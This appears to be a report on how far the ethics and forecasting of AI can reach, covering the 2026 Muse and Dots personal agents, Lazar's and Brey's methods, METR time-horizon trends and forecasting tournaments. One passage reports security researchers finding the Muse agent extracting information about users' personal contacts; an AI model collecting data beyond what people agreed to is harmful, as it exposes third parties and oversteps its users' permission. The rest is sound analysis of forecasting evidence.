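Meta launched its agent in September 2026, a few weeks before OpenAI launched Dots. Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026) presents it as a secure and private agent that proactively helps people meet their goals. According to The Information's *OpenAI Develops Features to Counter Grok Bot, Mulls Response to Meta’s Muse*, OpenAI was responding to personal agents from Meta and SpaceX. The best-known agents therefore belong to an established platform and to companies that may hope to become platforms, as Kapoor and colleagues expected. A startup called Instinct also sells an agent. This was a safe expectation, since OpenAI and Google had already released agents that could use a web browser when the paper appeared.

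The history of OpenClaw is better evidence. InternetUA's *Meta та OpenAI просувають ШІ-агентів Muse і Dots для повсякденних завдань* (2026), drawing on The Verge, reports that OpenClaw popularized the idea of an always-active agent and ran on people's own computers. So an agent under its users' control was possible and came first. It then inspired Meta's Muse, and OpenAI hired its creator, Peter Steinberger. Kapoor and colleagues had expected large companies to acquire or undercut small rivals, and hiring a rival's creator is at least close to that. But running an agent at home does not by itself protect anyone, since people also found privacy and security problems in OpenClaw.

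Early evidence on surveillance shows that the agents can collect a great deal, but not that they manipulate anyone. *OpenAI Dot vs. Meta Muse* (Parvez, 2026) explains that Muse and Dots can access users' emails, logins and calendars. *Meta's Muse AI collects private user data* (Hutchinson, 2026) relays a Wired report that security researchers found Muse extracting information about users' personal contacts. Those contacts may never have agreed to deal with an agent.

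The business plans also fit the argument. Bell (2026) reports in *Mark Zuckerberg says Meta is 'entering a new phase' with Muse* that Zuckerberg expects Muse to bring in more revenue per user than Meta's apps do. Sunny K S, in *Meta's Muse AI*, describes Zuckerberg's plan to earn it through transaction fees and subscriptions. Fees would give Meta a reason to steer purchases toward merchants that pay them, but that is not evidence that Meta has done so. InternetUA reports that both companies expect agents to tie users more closely to their services, though nobody has yet shown how many users would find it hard to leave.

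In September, Amazon blocked Meta's Muse assistant from shopping on its site, citing security, privacy and transparency. Bishop (2026), in *Amazon blocks Meta’s Muse AI assistant in new standoff over agentic shopping*, connects the block to a wider fight over who will control the relationship with customers. Meta had refused to withdraw the agent from the site, according to Kitson (2026), in *Amazon blocks shoppers who use Meta’s latest AI agent*. Amazon also plans to block agents from Google and OpenAI, according to TechSpot's *Amazon is blocking Meta's shopping AI agent* (2026).

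This kind of rivalry might prevent any single company from controlling how people shop, but it is bad for agent advocates, which are supposed to browse retailers' sites for their users. A retailer that can block Meta can more easily block a program on a customer's laptop. Open standards and competition rules therefore look more important than they did in 2025.

None of this measures whether power has become more concentrated. As of 2026, there are agents with roughly the assumed capability (*C*) and the feature of platform control (*F*), but there is no reliable measure of the harm (*H*) and there are few user-controlled agents to compare them with. It is also early, since *Frontier AI Ethics* (Lazar 2024) set out to examine how such systems would change society over five to ten years, a period that ends between 2029 and 2034. It aimed to identify the "most likely" changes, so it was closer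 to ordinary forecasting than Lazar's later method is.

### Three ways to work on transformative AI

Agents like Dots are well inside the horizon. Transformative AI is a harder case because it would rapidly change nearly every part of society and have abilities that are hard to describe in advance. Lazar's examples are agents that reliably fill whole jobs and perhaps set their own goals, and AI that greatly accelerates science. He compares predicting the results of unlimited scientific progress to predicting what would happen if a genie granted infinite wishes. He still describes three ways to work on the subject, from least to most ambitious.

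An ethicist can criticize a company's stated vision on its own terms. Suppose the company says it will build a superintelligence that is safe and does what people intend. Lazar asks how citizens would keep control over it. Even a perfectly obedient system might make so many decisions so well that the public lost the habit and the ability to govern itself. This criticism doesn't require forecasting whether the company will succeed, because it concerns whether anyone should support the attempt. But it can address only the futures that companies choose to describe.

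A bolder approach identifies which assumptions of existing institutions would fail. Political theories commonly assume that people are roughly equal in ability, can hurt one another and depend on one another. Software agents might split, merge and copy themselves. If they ever counted as persons with one vote each, anyone with enough computers could win an election. Markets, money and language also developed for humans, and agents that deal with each other thousands of times faster may need different conventions. Lazar compares the result to a specification sheet listing what later philosophers' theories will have to handle.

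This seems the most productive of the three. A list of weak assumptions stays useful in many futures, and people can check each entry without knowing when transformative AI will arrive. But the list doesn't show which assumption will fail first, or whether patching an existing rule would be enough.

The most ambitious approach is to build a moral or political theory for a society transformed by AI. Lazar wants theorists who do this to trace how AI would cause each change between present society and that one, which he thinks is better justified than imagining life ten years after transformative AI arrives. He also points out that if AI will affect everything, an analysis that changes only the AI and holds the rest constant is more likely to be wrong than one that includes the other changes.

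Describing each step of the transition makes mistakes easier to find, because a critic can challenge a particular step, but it doesn't make the outcome likely. If a theory describes six successive changes and each has an 80% chance given the ones before it, the chance that all six happen is about 26% (0.8⁶). The theory's author would do better to show which conclusions still hold if one of the changes doesn't happen.

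### Whether transformative AI is inside the horizon

Lazar ends by asking whether transformative AI will come from systems relevantly similar to existing ones, and whether the rest of the world will look more or less as it does now when people develop it. He argues that anyone who answers yes to both should think anticipatory ethics for transformative AI is feasible and urgent, and anyone who answers no to both should think it is neither. In 2025 Lazar answered yes to both. He saw a real chance of transformative AI within ten years, probably from the existing leading companies and with a broadly familiar design, and he thought the world was fairly stable despite that year's turmoil.

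The agents of 2026 support the first answer because they still combine a language model with software for using a computer and a browser, as the 2025 paper described. In *Navigating the AGI Reckoning*, a talk given after the break-in at Hugging Face, Lazar treats highly capable agents as "locked in". He says the best can already do a significant proportion of computer-based work, and that their main defects are in memory and creativity. He is less sure about an independently acting superintelligence, which he considers "plausibly beyond current architectures", though he advises against betting on that. He also notes that AI already contributes modestly to its own improvement, since Anthropic's engineers barely write code themselves. If that contribution grows, the design of AI systems could change faster than ethicists can study it.

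Similarity of design also guarantees less than Lazar's argument requires. He measures similarity by the relation between GPT-2, a language model from 2019, and DeepSeek's R1, a reasoning model from 2025. The two share a basic architecture, but in 2019 much of the debate about GPT-2 concerned machine-written fake news. Knowing how GPT-2 worked would have given an ethicist little insight into agents that book flights. The lessons that carried over were mostly general, such as the dependence of these systems on their training data.

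The second answer has fared worse, even in Lazar's own later assessment. He begins the talk with liberal democratic institutions "sliding into a basin of mutually reinforcing crises" as AI arrives. By the end of the 2030s, he says, networked computers could be unusable or AI-enabled authoritarianism could dominate the world. He states these background assumptions in a few lines and doesn't argue for them, but they are hard to reconcile with a method that holds institutions roughly fixed. He also expects rigid institutions to block many of AI's benefits without slowing its most serious risks. Institutions could be both rigid and declining if they fail because they don't adapt.

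The behavior of companies in 2026 gives more support to his original answer. OpenAI sells Dots by subscription, Meta wants transaction fees, and Amazon is defending its customer relationships, as companies have long done. Present institutions are still a sensible starting point for thinking about agents that take over more computer work in the next few years, but they would be a poor guide to a superintelligence that arrives after agents and automated research have changed the economy. Transformative AI covers both cases, so whether it lies inside the horizon needs a separate answer for each.

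### Objections to the horizon

Lazar's horizon depends on what people can "reasonably" understand and which extensions are "plausible", and he offers no measure of either. He defines transformative AI as having abilities that are hard to anticipate in detail, which seems to place it beyond the horizon, yet he argues that it is within it. He accepts that the answers to his test questions are a matter of degree. But a boundary that is a matter of degree cannot disqualify an argument, so two ethicists who disagree about a scenario cannot settle their disagreement by appealing to the horizon. They can still state which capability they assume and which institutions they hold fixed, so that a critic can dispute those assumptions.

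A more damaging objection is that the two things Lazar holds steady may change together. Agents alter the institutions they enter, and Amazon's ban changed the rules for them within two weeks of Muse's launch. The business model can change too. Much of the worry about platforms concerns how they capture attention to sell advertising. When an agent buys the groceries, nobody sees the advertisements beside them, and a company that earns transaction fees has more reason to influence purchases than to hold attention. The argument about platform agents still holds because Kapoor and colleagues also considered favoritism among sellers, but an analysis limited to advertising would have missed the change.

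Lazar recognizes this problem for transformative AI, so he wants ethicists to trace the transition. The events of September 2026 suggest that they should do the same for ordinary agents, in short steps, and revise the description of the institutions after each one.

Lazar's further claim that conditional projections "cannot plausibly contribute to AI hype" is too strong, because readers may take a conditional claim as a sign that its condition will come true. Repeated attention to a scenario can also plausibly make it seem more likely. News items raised AI's perceived capability in Hoes and Gilardi's experiments, but this is only indirect evidence that conditional projections can add to hype, because the items were not carefully worded conditional arguments.

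Kapoor and colleagues can also drift into forecasting. They write that they expect agents "ultimately" to take over most tasks for which people use the internet. They deny that platform agents are inevitable but call them the default path, which is a claim about probability. These forecasts may be right, and ethicists need something like them to decide which conditions deserve a year of work. The method reduces forecasting but does not eliminate it, and its users should state the forecasts they still rely on so that others can score them.

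### Brey's stages of development

*Anticipatory Ethics for Emerging Technologies* (Brey, 2012) ties the reliability of ethicists' claims about a technology to how far it has developed. During research, engineers are still working out basic techniques and may not know what devices will result, so claims about social consequences can be wholly speculative. During development, designs and prototypes exist, but nobody knows which ones society will accept or how people will use them. Once a technology is in wide use, its users encounter many of the problems themselves.

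A cautious ethicist can discuss only the generic issues that nearly every version of a technology will raise. People knew early on that nuclear energy would produce radioactive waste, whatever kind of reactor they built. Brey prefers to add forecasts of particular devices and uses, because they reveal more problems, though he concedes that they may be wrong. He asks for different evidence at three levels:

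| Level | What the ethicist studies | Main source of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Technology | Techniques and features common to most versions | Engineers |
| Artifact | Particular devices and procedures | Existing forecasts, panels of experts |
| Application | Uses by particular people in particular settings | The same, plus the ethicist's own studies of possible harms |

The ethicist then checks each description against a list of harms, rights, justice and well-being, looks for conflicts, and judges how serious each one is and how likely it is to matter. Brey admits that there is no secure method for making the forecasts, and that they will always miss some devices and uses.

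The levels help separate stronger claims about agents from weaker ones. Any agent that manages someone's correspondence needs access to private messages, so privacy is an issue at the technology level. OpenClaw ran on people's own computers, which shows that concentration of power is not an issue at that level. It depends on which agents companies build and the terms on which people use them. Brey's checklist has no entry for concentrated power, although an earlier list he criticized as too short included control, influence and power. An ethicist who followed his list would have to find the problem under harms to society or threats to democracy. The problem is harder to miss if the ethicist also describes the surrounding economy, as Lazar insists.

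Brey also discusses scenarios by Marianne Boenink and colleagues in which technology and morality change each other, including one about medical experiments on people in the Netherlands between 2010 and 2030. In such a scenario, people surrounded by personal data might come to care less about privacy. This approach handles changing institutions better than either Brey's own or Lazar's. Brey rightly objects that predicting which moral arguments will win does not show which ones should, but an ethicist who assumes that values will stay fixed is also making a prediction.

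Brey's stages fit language models less well than they fit reactors or drugs, because research, development and use now happen at the same time. In November 2026, when Dots were already on sale, OpenAI began routing Dots' tasks among several models and released two new models. A forecast about what a Dot can do may therefore be out of date within weeks. The generic claims last longer. For example, an agent has to read someone's mail to answer it, whichever model it runs on.

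## The case that forecasting can reach further

Even Lazar's ethicists rely on some forecasts. People who want better forecasting argue that predictions about AI can improve, as weather forecasts have, if forecasters break large questions into claims that events can prove wrong. Forecasters don't need to know now when AGI will arrive, as long as their 2027 estimates improve on their 2026 ones for reasons that other people can check.

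### How each method makes a claim testable

Trend extrapolation is the simplest method. A forecaster measures the same quantity repeatedly, fits a curve, and predicts the next measurement. A clear miss means the trend has changed or was never real. Sarma and colleagues add that separate trends, such as the computation used in training and the length of tasks AI can do, can support or contradict one another.

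Compute-based models start from a physical quantity. The most influential, which Ajeya Cotra built for the funder Open Philanthropy in 2020, projects when the computation available for AI will match the computing capacity of the human brain. Her median date was about 2050. Analyses that use newer data in such models give a date of about 2030.

Estimates of the brain's capacity differ by orders of magnitude, but the effect on the forecast depends on how fast computation grows. The computation used to train leading models has grown four- to sixfold a year since 2010. At fivefold growth, an anchor that is wrong by a factor of 1,000 moves the forecast date by 4.3 years (ln 1000 / ln 5). If growth slowed to a doubling every two years, the same error would move it by 20 years. The model therefore replaces part of the dispute about brains with a question about spending and chips, which analysts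 can track every quarter. It still assumes that brain-sized computation is enough for AGI, which analysts can't test by counting chips.

Expert panels make disagreement measurable. In a 2025 survey by the Forecasting Research Institute, a quarter of the experts gave an 81% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem by 2040, and another quarter gave 30%. If AI solves one by then, their Brier scores, where lower is better, will be 0.04 and 0.49. If not, they will be 0.66 and 0.09. But the wording of a question can matter as much as expertise. In the 2023 survey, the forecast was 2047 for machines outperforming people at every task, but 2116 for the full automation of labor.

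The fourth method is to forecast intermediate events whose outcomes will be known soon. Suppose one camp expects AI to do most AI research by 2030 and another does not. Both can estimate now how likely AI agents are to finish a month-long software project unaided by the end of 2027. If the first camp says 60% and the second says 20%, a success would triple the odds that the first camp is right, and an observer who started at 50% should move to 75%. A failure would halve the odds, and the observer should move to 33%.

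This works only if the camps disagree about the near term. *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI*, an essay by a member of the forecasting group Samotsvety, complains that some people who expect catastrophe hold no short-term views strong enough to bet on. If two camps give every earlier event the same probability, nothing that happens before the catastrophe can show which is right.

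### A worked example

The best-known trend comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, proposed measuring AI by its 50% time horizon, the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person needs, that a system completes half the time. They timed people with relevant expertise on a set of mostly software tasks and had AI agents attempt them too. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, the analysts then fit a logistic curve to each agent's results. In simple form it is

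P(success) = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*H*)^β)

where *t* is the time a person needs, *H* is the agent's horizon, and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *H*, the probability is one half.

From 2019 to 2025 the horizon doubled about every seven months. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, put it at up to 27 hours for public models in November 2026, with a doubling time of about 3.6 months. If the doubling time stays at *d* months, the horizon after *m* months is

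*H* = 27 × 2^(*m*/*d*)

| Date | Doubling every 3.6 months | Doubling every 7 months | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2027 | 272 hours | 89 hours | 3 |
| November 2028 | 2,740 hours | 291 hours | 9 |
| November 2029 | 27,600 hours | 950 hours | 29 |

At 2,000 working hours a year, 27,600 hours is almost 14 years of one person's work, and 950 hours is about six months. Both forecasters assume steady exponential growth from the same starting point, and both can cite METR's data to support their growth rate. The ratio between their forecasts doubles every 7.4 months. A forecast that the trend will continue therefore leaves a wide range of possibilities for 2029 unless it specifies a doubling time.

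The disagreement looks smaller when the two forecasters predict a date instead of a level. A horizon of 2,000 hours, a full working year, is 6.2 doublings above 27 hours. AI would reach it in October 2028 at the fast pace and in July 2030 at the slow one, a difference of 21 months. The curves are therefore more useful for judging roughly when to be ready than for predicting what AI will be able to do on a particular day.

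Later measurements should also show which pace is closer to the real one. In February 2027 the two curves give 48 and 36 hours, which are too close for existing tests to tell apart. By the following November they differ by a factor of three. A trend can thus support a forecast for the next year and a conditional forecast beyond that. For example, if the doubling time stays near 3.6 months, the horizon will pass 2,000 hours by the end of 2028.

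It cannot show that the condition will hold. In January 2026 Cotra, who now works at METR, expected a horizon of 24 hours at the end of the year, mainly by extending the trend. By November she was discussing a much steeper path. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) argues that if AI's contribution to AI research compounds, a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year. Even with milder assumptions, if the first doubling took 3.6 months and each later one took 20% less time than the one before, an unlimited number of doublings would fit into 3.6 / (1 − 0.8) = 18 months. Something would have to stop such a process, whether limits on chips, limits on electricity or the time experiments take, and the curve contains no information about when.

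### Capabilities are getting harder to measure

Kinniment and colleagues say in the full title of their update that the same capabilities are "getting harder to measure". METR (2026) noted that most of the tasks behind the original horizons took people eight hours or less. A test cannot rank new models if most of them pass it. In March 2026 the estimate for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 was about 12 hours, but Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gave a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. Longer tasks are expensive to add. Timing two experts on each of fifty 32-hour tasks takes 3,200 hours of work, so evaluators often estimate the human times instead.

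New tasks can also change the measured trend. When METR (2026) revised its task set in January, its estimate of the doubling time since 2024 fell from 109 days to 89. Over three years, that difference makes the forecast almost five times as large. A revision can also make an earlier forecast hard to judge. In March, Cotra raised her guess for the end of 2026 to more than 100 hours on the sort of tasks METR was then using. The 27 hours measured in November came from new, harder tasks, so that result neither confirms nor refutes her guess.

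An outside analysis, *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), allowed for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. The horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but at the fast pace an error of that size shifts a forecast date by only about four months. A 10% error in the doubling time, however, widens the 2029 forecast to a range of about 15,000 to 60,000 hours.

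Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, examined results from 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. Going from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks was much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. A straight line on METR's chart may therefore hide changes in how fast ability is improving. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that no existing measure of AI has equal steps, which makes any claim about the pace of progress shaky. Questions about whether agents can do a specific task by a specific date avoid this problem because they don't need a scale.

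A more practical worry is that the tasks may not resemble ordinary work. Developers can train models intensively on tasks whose answers a computer can check, and Epoch AI, a research group, found that the recent acceleration was concentrated in programming and mathematics. Kinniment and colleagues also tried tasks that call for judgment. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), AI models designed evaluations for METR's staff, who found none of them useful, and the models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

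In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six models tasks from Epoch's own work, and none met the standard Epoch sets for its employees. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points below Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, although the two roughly tie on Epoch's index of benchmark results.

*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) reports a far larger gap. Naam extrapolates an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours for the best models in September 2026. OpenAI's central estimate from its internal work is about 12 minutes and Google's is about 9, so the extrapolated horizon is 133 and 177 times as long. Naam reconstructed the 26.7 hours from Epoch's index and did not measure it directly, and some of the companies' tasks may have been impossible for anyone. But these two problems would have to account for a factor of more than a hundred. A manager deciding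 which jobs to give to agents should put more weight on the companies' internal records than on METR's curve.

Benchmarks also become less useful when developers optimize for them. Sarma and colleagues describe research in which GPT-4 guessed missing answer options on a popular knowledge test 57% of the time, a sign that it may have seen the questions in training. The version of Llama 4 Maverick that Meta entered in a public ranking was specially tuned and differed substantially from the one it released. The mathematicians who wrote the problems for the FrontierMath benchmark did not know that OpenAI had paid for its development and had access to most of its problems and solutions.

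### Which signals deserve more trust

Sarma and colleagues rank the signals that forecasters use by how consistent and independent they are.

| Signal | Robustness | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Growth in computation | High | Computation alone does not guarantee ability |
| Investment | High | Investors can be caught up in a bubble |
| Forecasts moving earlier | High | Definitions vary and participants may be biased |
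| Scaling laws | Medium | The relationship may break under new methods |
| Specific dates for AGI | Low | No track record, and small changes in assumptions matter |
| Economic effects | Low | Nobody knows how fast firms will adopt AI |

Scaling laws are regular relationships between a model's performance and the computation and data used to train it. The ranking shows why the strongest evidence often fails to answer a policymaker's question. Analysts can count chips and dollars fairly well, but a labor ministry that wants to forecast jobs in 2032 has to rely on the two weakest signals. The ranking doesn't measure how well each signal predicts the arrival of AGI, because nobody can measure that yet.

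The high rating for investment looks too generous. Sarma and colleagues concede that the companies spending the most also make many of the boldest forecasts, and that a company may spend mainly because it fears a rival will build advanced AI first. Survey respondents, market traders and modelers may also have moved toward earlier dates less independently than it appears, since they all react to the same new AI models and can read one another's forecasts.

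Independent checks could reduce some of these doubts, but few have been done. Single teams or individuals usually build the influential models, and nobody has systematically tried to reproduce their results, find errors in their code or vary their assumptions. By comparison, rival groups of weather forecasters have spent decades testing and refining their models. ErnestScribbler's reanalysis shows that one outsider can do useful work when the data are public.

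METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) draws on unusual access to the company, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers. METR adds that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. Readers can see METR's conclusions but cannot test the reasoning behind them. How much AI R&D is accelerating may be the most important question for anyone extending the time-horizon curve.

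### AI systems as forecasters

AI may also improve the forecasts. In November 2026 Alexander reported that AI systems equal or beat top human forecasters on standard questions, such as who will win an election. The best are specialized systems from start-ups, and he estimates that general models such as ChatGPT and Claude are about six months behind. A team of superforecasters costs thousands of dollars and takes weeks, while an AI forecaster can answer almost any question on request.

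One test is ForecastBench, run by the Forecasting Research Institute, which asks about events whose outcomes nobody knows yet. Harford (2026), in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*, gives scores of 68.9 for the typical superforecaster, 68.8 for the best specialized AI, 62.8 for an ordinary person, and just over 61 for general models without special tuning. A perfect forecaster would score 100, and one who always answered 50% would score 50. His description of the scale fits the formula

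Score = 100 × (1 − √*B*)

where *B* is the average Brier score. On that reading, superforecasters and the best AI both have a Brier score of about 0.10, an ordinary person has 0.14, and constant guessing at 50% has 0.25.

The near tie is less certain than the precise scores make it look. The superforecasters answered one set of questions in 2024 and the AI systems answered another in 2026, so the scores have to be adjusted for difficulty. According to ForecastBench, this adjustment becomes less reliable over time. The Metaculus Cup, a forecasting tournament, is a more direct test because people and AI systems forecast the same questions. Alexander cites it as further evidence that AI has caught up.

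He also lists kinds of questions on which AI forecasters are still unproven, including conditional questions, which policymakers most need. About a year earlier, the Forecasting Research Institute had found that AI did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. The experts Alexander spoke to thought AI was still behind the best superforecasters and expected gradual improvement.

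Causal questions are harder still, because a correct conditional forecast can point toward the wrong policy. Suppose there is an even chance that a wave of AI-enabled cyberattacks is under way. A government restricts AI models with 80% probability if it is and 20% if it is not. The chances of a major attack the following year are:

| | Restrictions | No restrictions |
|---|---|---|
| Wave under way | 50% | 60% |
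| No wave | 10% | 20% |

Restrictions lower the risk by ten percentage points whether the danger is high (from 60% to 50%) or low (from 20% to 10%). But governments mostly impose them when the danger is already high. The correct conditional forecast is therefore 0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 10% = 42% if the government restricts AI and 0.2 × 60% + 0.8 × 20% = 28% if it doesn't, which makes restrictions look harmful.

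The remedy is to forecast each combination of circumstances separately. Ten yes-or-no circumstances make 1,024 (2¹⁰) combinations, far too many for a human team but manageable for AI. The Forecasting Research Institute is testing this approach in *Freeciv*, a strategy game in which researchers can reload a saved position, change one thing and see what happens. Success there would be encouraging, though governments facing a new technology don't operate under a game's fixed rules.

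The most important exception on Alexander's list for this report is AI progress itself, which top human and AI forecasters have underestimated every year. An AI system with an excellent record of forecasting elections may be no better than human forecasters at predicting its own successors.

Harford raises a different reservation, which is that an official who simply receives "31%" from a machine doesn't learn which assumptions drive the forecast, as people do when they work through one together. Officials could keep some of that learning by making their own estimates first and then asking why the machine's were different.

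### Forecasts that change what they predict

A published forecast can change the outcome it predicts. The clearest case is Moore's law. Nordmann noted that the computer industry used it as a roadmap, and Gordon Moore said that such a trend becomes "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy", because companies know they will fall behind if they don't keep to it. The shared target also let firms, investors and governments plan for the same date.

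Moore's law was therefore accurate partly because it influenced the industry. If the industry had agreed on a slower doubling and budgeted for it, that forecast might also have come true. Physics and money still set limits, and a roadmap calling for ten times as many transistors every year would have failed. The law was useful to the companies involved anyway, because a firm designing equipment for a future generation of chips needed to know what everyone else would be ready to build and could learn this from the shared forecast.

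AI forecasts may have a similar effect. A forecast that AGI will come early attracts money and talent, which can make it arrive sooner. A shared forecast could also help safety researchers, regulators and power companies prepare in time. Sarma and colleagues warn that forecasters and AI companies share social circles and incentives, so they may all make the same mistake. An optimistic consensus could then sustain itself for years.

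A warning can have the opposite effect. Suppose AI agents have a 20% chance of causing a major blackout next year if nobody reacts, and every ten points in a published forecast prompt precautions that lower the risk by five points. Announcing 20% would bring the risk down to 10%, and the announcement would look exaggerated. A forecast that remains true after people have read it must satisfy

*p* = 0.20 − 0.5*p*

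which gives about 13%. The forecaster could instead publish the 20% as a conditional claim about a world without precautions. That would be more useful to a government deciding whether to act, but if the government does act, nobody can score it.

Forecasting is still useful despite reflexivity, but reflexivity changes what a good track record shows. A correct eclipse forecast shows knowledge of the solar system, while a company that correctly forecasts its own industry may mostly have shown that it could spend enough to make the forecast come true.

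### Whether AGI is a single threshold

Some AI researchers object that "When will AGI arrive?" has no answer because no single event would mark its arrival. AI abilities are uneven, so a system may write expert code and fail at simple physical reasoning. Sarma and colleagues point out that a system better than people in 80% of fields could be close to AGI or very far from it, depending on what is in the other 20%. They also consider whether the field is like an early science whose practitioners have not yet agreed on what counts as evidence. If so, more data might not settle the dispute.

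The objection does not undermine every definition of AGI. If AGI means matching human experts at every task, the threshold is clear, and uneven progress only makes it hard to see how far away it is. But people use many other definitions. The Samotsvety essay mentions at least five ways to make "human-level AGI" precise enough for a forecasting question. A Metaculus forecast of about 2033 and a survey date of 2047 conflict less than they seem to, because the Metaculus questions set a lower bar for AGI.

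One solution is to replace the single date with a group of narrower questions and combine the answers into an index, as Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology has proposed. For office work, the questions might be when agents can keep a company's accounts for a year, when insurers will cover their mistakes, and when firms using them will employ half as many clerks. Writing and forecasting a group of questions takes more work, and some ideas, such as humanity losing control, stay vague however many questions people ask. But most of these questions have clear answers, several could be settled before 2030, and a forecaster who is wrong about one can learn which part of the larger prediction needs to change.

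## How AI forecasts have turned out, and how far the skill carries over

By late 2026, events had settled enough narrow questions about AI to show how well people had forecast the answers. If careful forecasts had done no better than guesses, the future of AI would be unknowable in practice, whether or not Popper's argument is right. Even if they did well, it is harder to tell whether that skill carries over to AGI, jobs and catastrophe, which are what governments mostly want to know about. Someone who correctly predicted a test score may have no special knowledge of those subjects.

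### Predictions before anyone kept score

In 1958 Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, two founders of AI research, predicted that a computer would be the world's chess champion within ten years. Deep Blue beat Kasparov 39 years later. Simon wrote in 1965 that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man could do. In 1967 Marvin Minsky, another founder, expected researchers to largely solve the problem of artificial intelligence within a generation.

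Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala examined 95 predictions of when human-level AI would arrive. Sarma and colleagues quote the pair's finding that expert forecasts were "indistinguishable from non-expert predictions and past failed predictions". Experts and amateurs alike most often predicted that human-level AI was 15 to 25 years away.

Forecasters can keep pushing back their date for AI without reasoning badly. Someone who thinks AI has a 3.4% chance of arriving in any given year will always put the median date about 20 years away. If that rate is correct, AI still has a one-in-eight chance (0.5³) of not arriving within 60 years. So the long wait after the 1960s is only moderate evidence against such forecasts. The similarity between expert and amateur forecasts is stronger evidence against them, because it suggests that the experts' knowledge made no difference to their dates.

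In 2016 Katja Grace and colleagues asked 352 AI researchers more precise questions, covering 32 milestones. In 2023, after ChatGPT's release, Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* compared the answers with what had happened and judged the researchers' overall sense of the pace "just right". Later forecasts have been less accurate.

### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

Narayanan and Kapoor cited the wide disagreement about extinction among participants in the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. The tournament's organizers also wanted to find out whether people who were accurate on short-term questions could be trusted more on long-term ones. From June to October 2022, 169 superforecasters and domain experts answered questions about AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had resolved.

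The AI results surprised both groups. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities each group had assigned to the actual outcomes.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in 57 subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
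| Gold-medal performance at the Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

If the four outcomes had been independent, the superforecasters' figures would imply a chance of about 1 in 32,000 that all four would happen, and the experts' figures about 1 in 500. But better language models contributed to all of them. If the outcomes were closely linked, the superforecasters' joint probability could be as high as 2.3%, their figure for the least likely of the four. The superforecasters underestimated the pace of progress, but four related surprises are too few to measure by how much.

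By contrast, both groups overestimated progress in climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tons that year, while the median superforecaster had expected 0.32 million and the median expert 0.60 million.

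The experts expected faster progress than the superforecasters in both AI and climate technology. Their forecasts were more accurate than the superforecasters' on AI but less accurate on climate technology. Their advantage on AI may therefore come partly from a general tendency of specialists to expect fast progress in their own field. Across all the resolved questions, the two groups were about equally accurate.

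Both did far better than educated members of the public, who scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, at about the third percentile. But individual participants failed to beat two simple rules, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the existing trend. Taking the median of the participants' forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, enough to slightly beat the no-change rule but not the trend rule. The rules had an advantage because many questions concerned slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that did not happen.

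### Accuracy and beliefs about extinction

The median superforecaster in the tournament gave AI a 0.38% chance of causing human extinction by 2100, and the median expert gave it 3%. For extinction from any cause, the medians were 1% and 6%, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*. Participants' short-run accuracy gives no reason to prefer either group's figures, because the correlations between that accuracy and beliefs about long-term risks were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant.

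The test was too weak to show that accuracy is irrelevant. With 169 participants, a correlation has to reach about 0.15 in either direction to be statistically significant. If forecasting skill had a correlation of 0.3 with lower estimates of risk, but scores on the 38 questions had a correlation of only 0.5 with skill, the expected correlation in the data would be 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15. The tournament would then have had only about an even chance of detecting the link.

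More basically, the participants most and least worried about AI largely agreed on 45 shorter-run indicators, so those results could not favor either side. Readers of the announcement also questioned the sample. About 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, and 51% dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters.

Views on risk did correlate with one other measure, skill at predicting other participants' forecasts. The participants who were best at this gave lower probabilities of catastrophe from every source. That may reflect good judgment, but it may only mean that they understood their colleagues.

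The institute later brought together 22 people to find better test questions. They were divided into a "concerned" group that put the risk of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20% and a "skeptical" group that put it at 0.12%. They looked for questions resolving by 2030 whose answers would change their minds the most. A few useful questions from the original tournament are also still open. One is whether Nick Bostrom will affirm by 2030 that AGI exists, which superforecasters gave a 1% chance and experts 9%. A yes would favor the experts by nine to one, while a no would barely distinguish the two groups.

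### Researchers' moving dates

One group has repeatedly surveyed AI researchers about when machines will outperform people at every task. The median answer was 2061 in 2016, 2060 in 2022 and 2047 in 2023. For the full automation of labor, the median answer moved from 2164 in 2022 to 2116 in 2023.

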